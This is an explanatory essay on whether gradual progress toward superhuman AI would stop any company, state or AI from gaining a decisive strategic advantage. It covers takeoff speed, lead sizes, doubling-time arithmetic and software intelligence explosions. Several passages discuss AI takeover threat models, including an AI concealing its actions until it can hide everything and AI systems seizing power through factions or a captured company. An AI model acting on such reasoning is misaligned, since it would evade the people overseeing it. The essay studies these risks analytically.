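# How a gradual transition to superhuman AI could avoid giving any one developer decisive power

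## What a decisive advantage is, and why gradual progress might prevent one

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over everyone else, in technology and in other respects, that is large enough for "complete world domination". The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term and defined it this way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His main worry was that a single project would build a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, before anyone else came close. Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale expects takeoff to last months to years, with several projects going through it at the same time, because today's large language models need long training runs. If that is right, perhaps no company, state or AI system would ever get far enough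 ahead to dominate the rest.

Bostrom's definition sets a high bar. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to get the governments it wanted. Mateusz, in work for the research group Convergence Analysis, uses these wars to argue that being "merely much more powerful" is not enough. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age tools and have driven off every visitor. The island is the weaker example, because a modern army could take it within hours. The islanders remain independent because other people choose not to invade, having no reason to inflict the deaths an invasion would involve.

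The United States after 1945 may be a much larger example of ability without willingness. For several years it alone had atomic bombs and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but Eisenhower recoiled from the number of people it would kill. In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace (2014) led an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, and its members disagreed about whether the United States had held a decisive advantage. One thought it could have won control of the world by bombing Soviet cities with its first few weapons and building more while the country reeled. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and guessed that it would have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. If the first reader was right, those years included a window of dominance,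 which is a period, however short, in which one actor holds a decisive strategic advantage.

pimpale would count an advantage as decisive only if its holder might plausibly use it. For ranking threats that makes sense. But it leaves everyone's safety resting on the character of whoever is in front, and leaders get replaced. An AI system running on the leader's computers may not share the leader's scruples either. A transition that is safe only because the strongest actor behaves well has still had a window of dominance in it.

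### Speed, smoothness, gap and adoption

Arguments about takeoff easily go wrong because "slow" and "gradual" have several meanings. This confusion led Matthew Barnett to compile a catalogue, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. Avoiding it requires separate names for four quantities.

Speed is how fast AI improves. Bostrom measured it by the time it takes to get from human level to superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Smoothness is whether the improvement comes in small steps or jumps, and one can measure a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals.

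The gap between the leader, who has the most capable AI, and the followers can be measured as a time lag or a capability ratio. The time lag is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability ratio is how many times greater the leader's capability is than the follower's at the same moment. The faster capability grows, the larger the ratio for a given lag. A six-month lag means a ratio of about 1.4 if capability doubles every year, but 64 if it doubles every month.

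Adoption is how quickly the world puts AI to use. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it measurably affects society. Productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after American factories adopted it. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot requires far less change than reorganising a factory around one. AI could advance quickly inside a laboratory while the wider economy changes little.

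Smooth progress can be very fast. Sarma and colleagues cite measurements showing that the length of research-like tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubled about every seven months from 2019. No single step has to be large, but at that rate the length grows more than threefold in a year and about 380-fold in five years.

Slow progress can also be one-sided. Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that over the two centuries of industrialisation, a handful of advanced nations divided most of the world among themselves. The presence of the others stopped any one of them from taking all of it. The economist Robin Hanson expects a different combination for AI, with output doubling in months while the different projects stay fairly evenly matched. So knowing that progress will be smooth, or even slow, is not enough to predict how power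 will be distributed.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

The best-known case for expecting a spread of power comes from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now doubles roughly every 25 years, which means it grows a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be much faster than current growth. The definition requires a period in which AI is already remaking the economy to come before the period in which it does so overwhelmingly.

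History mostly follows that order. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searched estimates of world output since prehistory for any doubling that was not preceded by another doubling over a period up to four times as long. It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The figures for those millennia are very rough, but people compare AI to transitions like the beginning of farming, so the record is less reassuring than the small number of exceptions suggests.

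Christiano expects a slow takeoff because whoever can build a very powerful AI could have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and that one would still be extremely useful. People would buy it, sell it and arm themselves with it. A slow takeoff therefore means more change earlier. By the time anyone has artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, earlier systems will have already transformed the world, and the leader's rivals will own some of them.

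Christiano granted that a 12-month lead in AGI might be enough for a decisive advantage. But he thought that in a world where progress had already sped up so much, getting such a lead would be about as hard as getting airplanes 30 years before anyone else. The comparison works only if keeping a lead gets harder in step with the pace of progress. Kokotajlo denies this because he thinks leaks and spying will not speed up as much as research does.

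Many people have built a more general view on Christiano's picture. Kokotajlo, who argues against this view, paraphrases it as holding that no project can out-innovate the rest of the world combined, so there will always be other projects and other AIs "only slightly less powerful", and coalitions will form against whoever is in front. This claims much more than the doubling test requires, since output could double in four years and then in one with nearly all of the growth inside a single country. According to *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, Christiano expects neither a sudden jump nor a decisive advantage, Kokotajlo thinks a decisive advantage is possible without a jump, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, expects both.

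Yudkowsky disputes the step from "slightly worse" to "nearly as useful". When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, he gave the first nuclear reactor as a counterexample. An almost-critical pile existed about an hour before the critical one, but it produced almost no power. His other example was chimpanzees, which have most of the machinery of a human brain but not even part of a space programme. Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas AI companies constantly select for usefulness and will adopt any easy improvement as soon as it is available.

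That is a good answer for products that people already want and can measure. It is weaker for abilities that become useful only past a threshold, which include some of the abilities that matter for dominance. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing still gets caught, so it has reason to wait until it can hide everything. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

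### From a lead to dominance

Three kinds of actor could end up dominant: a company, a state, or AI systems themselves. A state can display a new weapon and get its way by threatening to use it. A company that built a drone swarm would have to keep it secret, because its own government could shut it down. pimpale thinks hidden capabilities like this are more harmful than displayed ones, since their owner gains nothing from them without using them. AI systems that do not share their developer's aims could gain the advantage through the developer's own project, while the company believed it was winning. A coalition could also dominate, and pimpale thinks a treaty organisation strong enough to stop every rival project would give its leading members a collective decisive advantage.

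Whoever the actor is, being ahead in AI does not amount to ruling anything. Several things have to happen in between.

1. The lead has to widen, or at least last long enough to use. If the leader needs a year to build factories or weapons with its better AI, and the nearest follower is a month behind, the follower will have much the same AI for eleven of those twelve months. The usual reason for expecting a lead to widen is that AI can do AI research, so that the best AI speeds up work on its own successor.
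2. The lead has to stay private. Ideas get out through spies, departing staff and published papers, and customers can study a product and copy it.
3. The lead has to turn into wealth, in the broad sense of money, chips, factories and arms. Christiano did a rough sum in KatjaGrace's reading group. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a 10,000-fold gain would leave it with a modest fraction of world output. He allowed for one exception. If the value of AI research relative to everything else shot up before anyone expected it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could find itself holding 90%.
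4. The lead has to overcome resistance. Governments can seize a company's assets, and Christiano thought this likelier than a rich company seizing theirs. States can form alliances. Some of them have a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack, and a leader who cannot remove it has to reckon with losing its own cities.

The order is not rigid. A small group with a good enough cyberweapon or an engineered disease might get from secrecy to force with very little wealth in between. For most routes, though, blocking one step is enough to stop the leader, and different steps can be blocked at different times. Copying might keep followers close in the early years, and nuclear deterrence might restrain the leader later, once laboratories have learned to keep secrets. But at least one step has to be blocked at every moment and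 for every possible leader, including in the months when one safeguard is weakening and the next is not yet in place.

A faction could also take a shortcut by capturing a government from within, which would give it an existing army without requiring a lead over foreign rivals. pimpale asks whether a rogue employee who controlled a superintelligence for a few hours, or officers who held it for a few days in a coup, could achieve world domination. The reading group compared AI systems seizing power to Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Some members objected that the Spaniards were helped by disease, hostages, and large numbers of local rebels who expected to benefit. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have such allies too. It might advise one side on strategy in a war between human factions, and be in charge when the war was over.

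For a gradual transition to avoid dominance altogether, the chain from a lead in AI to dominance has to stay broken throughout, and the shortcut has to stay closed. People have proposed four main ways to break the chain. With competition, several developers stay so close together that none has time to exploit its lead. With slow adoption, regulation, construction and reorganising workplaces take so long that followers catch up before a lead in AI becomes a lead in anything else. With deterrence, weaker states threaten sabotage or retaliation that the leader cannot prevent. With agreement, the strongest states hold back together. For example, in *AI 2040*, a roadmap that Kokotajlo discussed with Lawfare, the United States and China make their AI research transparent to delay superintelligence.

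## How long a lead must be to become decisive

How far ahead a leader must be depends on how fast technology is advancing. A warship ten years out of date was still good in 1700 but close to useless by 1860, because iron-hulled steamships had overtaken the best fleets of 1850. Kokotajlo built his 2019 argument on this difference. For the sake of argument, he accepted a forecast he had heard from Christiano, that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He argued that even then there was at least a 30% chance that a single project, or a single AI, would become able to take over.

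1. In the industrial era, a state with a 30-year technological lead over everyone else could have conquered the world.
2. When progress speeds up, the lead required shrinks in proportion. At ten times the speed 3 years would do, and at a hundred times 0.3 years, or about four months.
3. Leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common among technology projects.
4. A project could keep such a lead for several years, or lengthen it, because leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research.

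No state took over the world during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo argues that this is because none could keep its inventions to itself for 30 years. Britain passed laws to stop its machinery from spreading, but spies and entrepreneurs got blueprints and expertise past customs officials. A single company has much less to hide than a whole economy, and if technology advanced faster, it would not have to hide it for as long.

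He also sketched how this might happen with AI. The leading companies stop publishing and rely on money from investors or governments, but still use everyone else's discoveries. The front-runner starts a year ahead, and leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. By then, Kokotajlo wrote, six months equals 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but his own multipliers give 5 to 50 years. Six months would reach his 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as in the industrial era.

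### Was 30 years ever enough?

Kokotajlo compared military strength across time using chess's Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He put Germany in 1939 about 400 points above Poland, and the Axis powers in 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which gives them roughly a 15% chance of winning. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have been 400 points above the entire world of 1910, and that several times in the last 300 years the strongest state had at least that large a lead over the whole world of 30 years earlier.

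Chess ratings summarise the results of real games, but armies from different periods have never fought each other. Kokotajlo's evidence is that weapons went out of date quickly. He thinks one ship of a new type could often have sunk a fleet of the old type, and that modern pilots fighting planes 30 years older could shoot down as many as their ammunition allowed.

One reader of the essay replied that the Germany of 1939 would have run out of fuel in the world of 1910, because it depended on imports that world could not have supplied. The reader added that the steel and oil industries of 1910 could not have kept its army moving. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have conquered western Europe first and rebuilt its supplies from there. When the reader persisted, Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, allowed that the objection might be right. The objection matters for AI because the leader might be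 a single company. Even if its software were 30 years ahead, the company would still have to buy its steel, electricity and machine tools from an economy that had not advanced as far.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar argument from the 1991 Gulf War in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of one to three years would give as great an advantage as the coalition had, and he thinks a few months might be enough if AI improves fast enough.

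The Gulf War is weaker evidence than it looks. Biddle (1996) argues in *Victory Misunderstood* that technology produced such a lopsided result only because the Iraqis made serious mistakes. American Marines with 1960s tanks lost fewer tanks than the Army did with its newest ones. Biddle's best evidence comes from a computer simulation of one battle, in which an American cavalry regiment attacked Iraq's elite Republican Guard in a sandstorm. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, and their forward posts gave no warning of the attack. With those mistakes included, the simulated Americans lost 2 vehicles and the Iraqis lost 86. When the analysts corrected both mistakes without changing the American technology, the Americans lost almost 50 vehicles, more than 70% of their force, and the Iraqis lost about 30.

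Correcting only one of the two mistakes hardly helped the defenders. The Americans still wiped them out and lost between two and five vehicles. Biddle concludes that better technology makes every error more damaging. A follower can make up for decades of inferior equipment if it fights almost perfectly, but not if it makes a single serious mistake. These are simulations of one battle in open desert, so the exact losses matter less than how much they changed when the defenders' mistakes were corrected. The lead that was decisive against Iraq might not be decisive against the United States or China, and it would have to be decisive against every rival at once to give anyone control of the world.

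Nuclear weapons suggest that for some technologies the necessary lead is much shorter than 30 years. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano guessed that a four-year lead would have been decisive and a two-year lead probably would not. He considered this far shorter than for any other technology, and attributed it to physics. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between, so there was no slightly worse bomb for other countries to build first.

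The United States had almost exactly that lead in nuclear weapons. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. Several readers who replied to Christiano doubted that this lead was decisive, because as late as 1948 the Americans had fewer than 100 bombs and only slow, vulnerable aircraft to carry them. For most of those four years, the Americans were further ahead in knowing how to build bombs than in having usable ones. One reader thought the advantage would have become decisive after ten years. One reader added that software is different, since anyone who has written it can copy it at once. That shortens the wait for an AI that can do damage through computers alone, but an AI that first has to design weapons would still have to wait for them to be built.

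Thirty years is therefore a rough guess for large industrial states. The necessary lead could be several times shorter if the leader has a weapon with no weaker version, or longer if the opponent is skilled. Kokotajlo's claim that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up does not depend on the exact starting figure, and it can be tested with simple arithmetic.

### Doubling times

Suppose the leader's capability doubles every T months, and a follower moves along the same path L months behind. The follower is now where the leader was L months ago. Since then the leader has doubled L/T times, so

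capability ratio = 2^(L/T)

If capability doubles every year, a leader with a four-month lead is 26% better than the follower (2^(4/12) ≈ 1.26). If progress speeds up until capability doubles every six weeks, the same four-month lead makes the leader more than six times better.

The formula also works in reverse. If a leader needs a ratio of R to dominate, the lag that gives it that ratio is

L = T × log2(R)

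where log2(R) is the number of doublings it takes to multiply something by R. A tenfold ratio takes 3.3 doublings. That is about 40 months when capability doubles every year, and 10 months when it doubles every three months.

| Doubling time | Ratio if the lag stays at 4 months | Lag that would keep the ratio at 1.26 | Lag that gives a tenfold ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.26 | 4 months | 40 months |
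| 6 months | 1.59 | 2 months | 20 months |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.5 months | 6.3 | 2 weeks | 5 months |

The last column supports Kokotajlo's second step. If dominance depends only on the capability ratio, the lag it requires shrinks in proportion to the doubling time.

Nobody knows what R is, so these numbers are only illustrative. With a doubling time of one year, a one-year lead would be decisive if R were 2, but the leader would need a lead of more than six and a half years if R were 100. R also depends on what one measures. At today's rate of economic growth, a 30-year lead over the rest of the world would amount to only about a 2.3-fold advantage in output. A battleship that could sink an entire older fleet had a much larger advantage than that in fighting power.

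One reader of Kokotajlo's work suggested that the lead needed would be at most half of the world's output, since an actor that controlled more than that could presumably win by ordinary military force. Kokotajlo agreed that a better measure was worth looking for and proposed listing the skills that might let someone take over and finding a separate measure for each.

In the second column, rivals stay four months behind while progress speeds up, so a small lead becomes a large one even if the leader does nothing special. In the third, the lag shrinks along with the doubling time, and the leader is never more than 26% better. Kokotajlo's original argument assumed that lags stay roughly fixed or grow, but he later decided that this was wrong.

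### Leads in ideas and leads in time

The mistake was in a simple model he had used to answer the objection that no project can out-innovate the rest of the world combined. In the model, many projects make discoveries and choose which to publish and which to hoard. Every project can use whatever is public plus its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most to work with, even if it makes only a small share of the world's discoveries. If having more ideas also helps it find new ones, its hoard grows faster than anyone else's.

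In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 hoarded ideas and its rival has 10. If the rival gains 30 ideas a year, it needs three years to reach the leader's present position. If the whole world speeds up tenfold and the rival gains 300 a year, it can close the same 90-idea gap in 0.3 years. The leader's lead in time has shrunk by nine-tenths, even though nobody has stolen its ideas and it has not slowed down.

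How much of the lead disappears depends on where new ideas come from. Kokotajlo first supposed that every project hoards all its ideas. He compared this to two identical cars accelerating up the ramp to a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if a leader has 200 ideas, a follower has 100, and both totals double every year, they will have 1,600 and 800 after three years. The leader's advantage will have grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the follower will still be exactly one year behind.

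Then he supposed that the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public sources. This is like a strong wind pushing both cars and providing most of their acceleration. The front car gains a little distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

To stay three years ahead while the rival's pace rises from 30 ideas a year to 300, the leader would have to increase its hoard from 90 ideas to 900. At the old pace, 900 ideas would have been a 30-year lead. Kokotajlo therefore concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the 20th century.

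His figures also allow a rough estimate of how long it takes to build a decisive hoard. The estimate assumes that 900 ideas are enough, since they amount to 30 years of progress at the old pace. It also assumes that the leader starts with 90, keeps all its own discoveries secret, and never loses one to a leak or independent discovery, while everyone else publishes. If the world makes 300 discoveries a year and the leader makes 10% of them, its hoard grows by 30 a year and takes 27 years to reach 900. If the leader makes 30% of them, it takes nine years. Both are longer than a takeoff of a few years.

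The same calculation is much less reassuring at the fast end of Christiano's range. If the world makes 3,000 discoveries a year, a leader with 10% of them reaches 900 in 2.7 years, and one with 30% reaches 900 in about 11 months. Shared progress still shortens the leader's lead in time, but when progress is very fast, a lead also takes less time to become decisive.

The difficulty of keeping secrets could then stop the leader. If a hoarded idea stays secret for six months on average, the hoard levels off at about six months' worth of the leader's own discoveries. For a leader with 30% of 3,000 discoveries a year, that is 450 ideas, half of the 900 it needs. If secrets last a year, the hoard can reach 900. The model treats all ideas as equally useful and ignores how old ideas help in finding new ones, which would speed the leader up. But it shows that leaks matter more as research gets faster.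 Kokotajlo still expects leaks to speed up less than research, and said he was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

The automatic shrinking keeps rivals close only if most of each one's progress comes from sources open to all. Even with ten laboratories in the race, if all of them keep their work secret, each follower can build only on its own discoveries. Its lag then stays fixed at best, and the leader's advantage grows as it does in the table when the lag stays at four months. Publishing is the simplest way to share progress, but Christiano pointed out that companies also sell one another the use of private technology, so a project that refuses to trade may fall behind those that do.

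### What survives the correction

Kokotajlo recommended leaving the essay out of an annual collection of the site's best work, and told one reader that its core argument now led to "something close to the opposite conclusion". He still believed that a 30-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common, but he gave up the claim that a leader could easily keep such a lead while the whole world accelerated.

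Kokotajlo did not conclude that gradual progress is safe, because research might be concentrated enough for the leader to supply much of its own acceleration. He guessed that if one corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, this would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. The estimate above suggests that 30% would be enough at a hundred times the industrial pace but not at ten times, unless the leader's discoveries also sped up its own research.

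Nobody publishes figures for each developer's share of relevant research, but shares of computing power give some idea of how concentrated the field is. According to *Why America Wins*, an analysis by Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power and does not use all of it for AI. OpenAI has 5 to 10%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1%. On this measure, even Google would have to double its share to reach 30%. However, research could be more concentrated than chips, because companies spend much of their computing power on serving customers, and a few laboratories may be doing most of the work that matters for dominance. A merger or a government pooling its country's laboratories could also suddenly create a 30% project.

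Time may also be the wrong measure of a lead. A reader of the *Review* asked whether the ability to dominate depends on how many ideas the leader has that others lack, regardless of how quickly they could catch up. Kokotajlo replied that it might. He called his model "a bit janky" and said he lacked the data for the ideal test, which would be to check whether the lead needed for dominance had shrunk in proportion to the speedup in discovery.

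How long a lead must be probably depends on what the hoarded ideas are for. If they make the leader slightly better at everything, rivals who are four months behind will soon have the same improvements, and the leader has little time to use its small advantage. If ten of the 90 ideas together provide a way to disable every other country's military computers, the leader needs the lead only for as long as the attack takes. Another reader called the first kind of advantage "broad" and the second "tall". He expected tall advantages to come in bursts, because a newly opened field has easy discoveries that the first entrant can make quickly. An actor that was only a little ahead on average could then be far ahead in one dangerous field for a few months. The capability ratio therefore has to stay low in each field that could be decisive, which is much harder to check than an average.

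How long a lead must be also depends on the leader's initial size. One critic of the 2019 essay noted that the 30-year figure comes from great powers, which were already a sizeable part of the world. If its resources doubled every year and the rest of the world did not grow, a state with an eighth of the world's resources would match the world's original total in three years. A project that spends a billion dollars a year, about 1/100,000 of world output, would need almost seventeen years.

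Christiano accepted the argument for states. In a comment that Kokotajlo quotes in the *Review*, he wrote that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" technologically and eventually win a war easily. He added that this will tend to happen over shorter periods if economic and technological progress accelerate. His doubts were about smaller actors such as companies. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company that took over the American government from within, perhaps after its own AI systems had taken over the company, rather than one that fought the United States.

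This concession makes the case for gradual progress less reassuring. Christiano mainly argued that a company hoarding its technology would fall behind competitors that sold more, because it would need sales to pay for chips and equipment. A state can avoid this problem. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could let its private companies trade and grow, tax them, and spend the money on a secret project. The project's budget would then grow with the economy. Open progress would keep the companies close to one another, while a state with a large share of the world's laboratories would pull ahead of other states.

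In AI 2027, a scenario Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in 2025, China is only a few months behind the United States as superintelligence approaches, yet the leading country gains a decisive technological and military advantage by default. According to measurements cited by Sarma and colleagues, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, AI with a four-month lead could complete tasks about 1.5 times as long as its rival could. For the same lead to produce a tenfold difference, capability would have to double about every five weeks. Progress speeds up so much in the scenario because AI systems take over AI research.

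## Whether AI that does AI research widens the leader's gap

AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next, and AI systems now do some of each. When they find a way to make AI software more efficient, the same chips can run more AI systems, or better ones, and these can look for the next improvement. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that once AI can do all of this research, the loop could cause a "software intelligence explosion", meaning extremely fast progress even without more chips. The developer that automated its research first would start to accelerate while its rivals still depended on people.

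AI that does AI research faces diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Progress speeds up only if the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

### Returns to research

The parameter r measures which of these effects is stronger. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all the research done so far) doubles. Davidson calls the value of r the crucial empirical question.

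Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed.

1. Software efficiency doubles, so the same chips now do twice as much research each month.
2. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did.
3. It therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long.

If r is 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research, but the research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes only 71% as long. If r is 0.5, the next doubling needs four times as much research and takes twice as long. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and every doubling takes the same time.

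In the table, the first doubling always takes six months. The last two columns compare the leader with a follower that automates its research four months later, has the same number of chips, and learns nothing from the leader.

| r | 1st doubling | 3rd doubling | 5th doubling | Leader's software advantage after its 1st doubling | After its 5th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 24 months | 96 months | 1.5 times | 1.02 times |
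| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 4.8 months | 3.8 months | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 1.6 times | 4.4 times |

Depending on r, the same four-month lag can turn into a large advantage or almost none.

Taken literally, the last row leads to infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months. Such growth is called hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, points out that in finite systems frictions usually slow hyperbolic growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where AI research would start to level off. Levelling off would let a follower catch up eventually, but the leader's advantage would be greatest in the steep middle of the curve, and it could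 dominate for a time during that period.

Davidson's central estimate of r is about 1.2, and he treats anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible. He started from data on image recognition, where training efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research input, and then adjusted for how automated research on today's models would differ. His range covers every row of the table, and his central estimate is close enough to 1 that if it is a modest overestimate, progress would slow down rather than accelerate. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models do not fit the problem well.

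In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) turned this uncertainty into a forecast, using a growth model with three main inputs: how much automation speeds up research at first, the returns to further research, and how far software is from the limits of efficiency. They think a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which came from both better software and more chips, but the explosion would have to produce that progress with software alone.

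These forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much a four-month lead would matter. AI developers often measure progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it has been growing about tenfold a year. If developers made three years of progress in one, a four-month lead would equal a year of ordinary progress, or ten times the effective compute. If they made ten years of progress in one, it would equal more than three years, or roughly 2,000 times the effective compute. By Davidson and Houlden's odds, the second case is unlikely but not remote.

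### Whether a shortage of chips slows the loop

The table leaves out experiments. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it, which takes chips. If a laboratory gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, those researchers might end up waiting for the same chips to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity is the percentage by which a cost-minimising laboratory raises its ratio of labour to compute when labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute. At zero, research needs the two in fixed proportion, so extra labour is useless without extra compute. Below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of chips limits the pace of research however much labour there is. Above 1, they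 are substitutes, and adding labour can raise the pace without limit even if the supply of chips is fixed.

The next table shows how much faster research would go if labour increased but compute did not. The estimates use a standard formula in which the two start out equally important.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
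| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | no ceiling |

A small difference in elasticity has little effect at first but an enormous effect later. With ten times the labour, elasticities of 0.8 and 1 give almost the same result. The question is therefore hard to settle from early experience, because laboratories could see healthy gains for some time before they reached the ceiling.

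In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute directly. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how the companies' mix of researchers and compute changed as relative costs changed. In their basic model, labour and compute were substitutes, with an elasticity well above 1. When they allowed for the possibility that useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest models, the elasticity was close to zero, which would stop a software intelligence explosion almost immediately. Ten years of data from four companies is too little to show which version is right, and the answer depends mostly on how large an experiment has to be.

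Davidson replies to the bottleneck argument that as algorithms become more efficient, an experiment of a given quality needs fewer chips, so the same stock of chips can run more experiments. Better researchers also waste fewer experiments. He doubts that estimates from the wider economy, where companies substitute machines for workers over a modest range, apply to a laboratory with vast numbers of very fast AI researchers. Some improvements also need little compute, and one such route would be enough to keep progress going. Eth and Davidson likewise concluded that there are possible workarounds for expensive experiments and for the months it takes to train a new model from scratch. These arguments concern what laboratories could do and are not based on new measurements. The efficiency argument also fails if only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, because those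 models keep growing.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that chips limit AI progress. They observed that compute and the length of tasks AI can complete both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and inferred that task length must grow in proportion to compute. But their model assumes that better algorithms come from spending on compute, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. The period they studied also ended just as AI began to do a noticeable share of the research.

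### What the laboratories measured in 2026

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Dmytro Syzov (2026), reporting on the figures for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, adds that Claude collaborated on about 90% of the work and that more than 30,000 AI agents were working at the company at once.

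The 26% is a share of work, so it cannot be read as a speed-up. If a quarter of a laboratory's work became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the laboratory would work only about a third faster. This is Amdahl's law: the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the others. Anthropic ran into this limit by June, when Claude was producing so much code that human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is more striking than the 26% itself. Sarma and colleagues suggest that policymakers who expect AGI to be far off should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

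Output of code is easier to count. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, tried to work out what this implied for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, his simplest model makes each of them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. He then used a rule proposed by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

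speed of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, 2.8 times the labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's best guess for the gain in labour was slightly lower, about 2.5 times. AI may write longer code for the same job, and researchers may be producing a lot of code that has little value.

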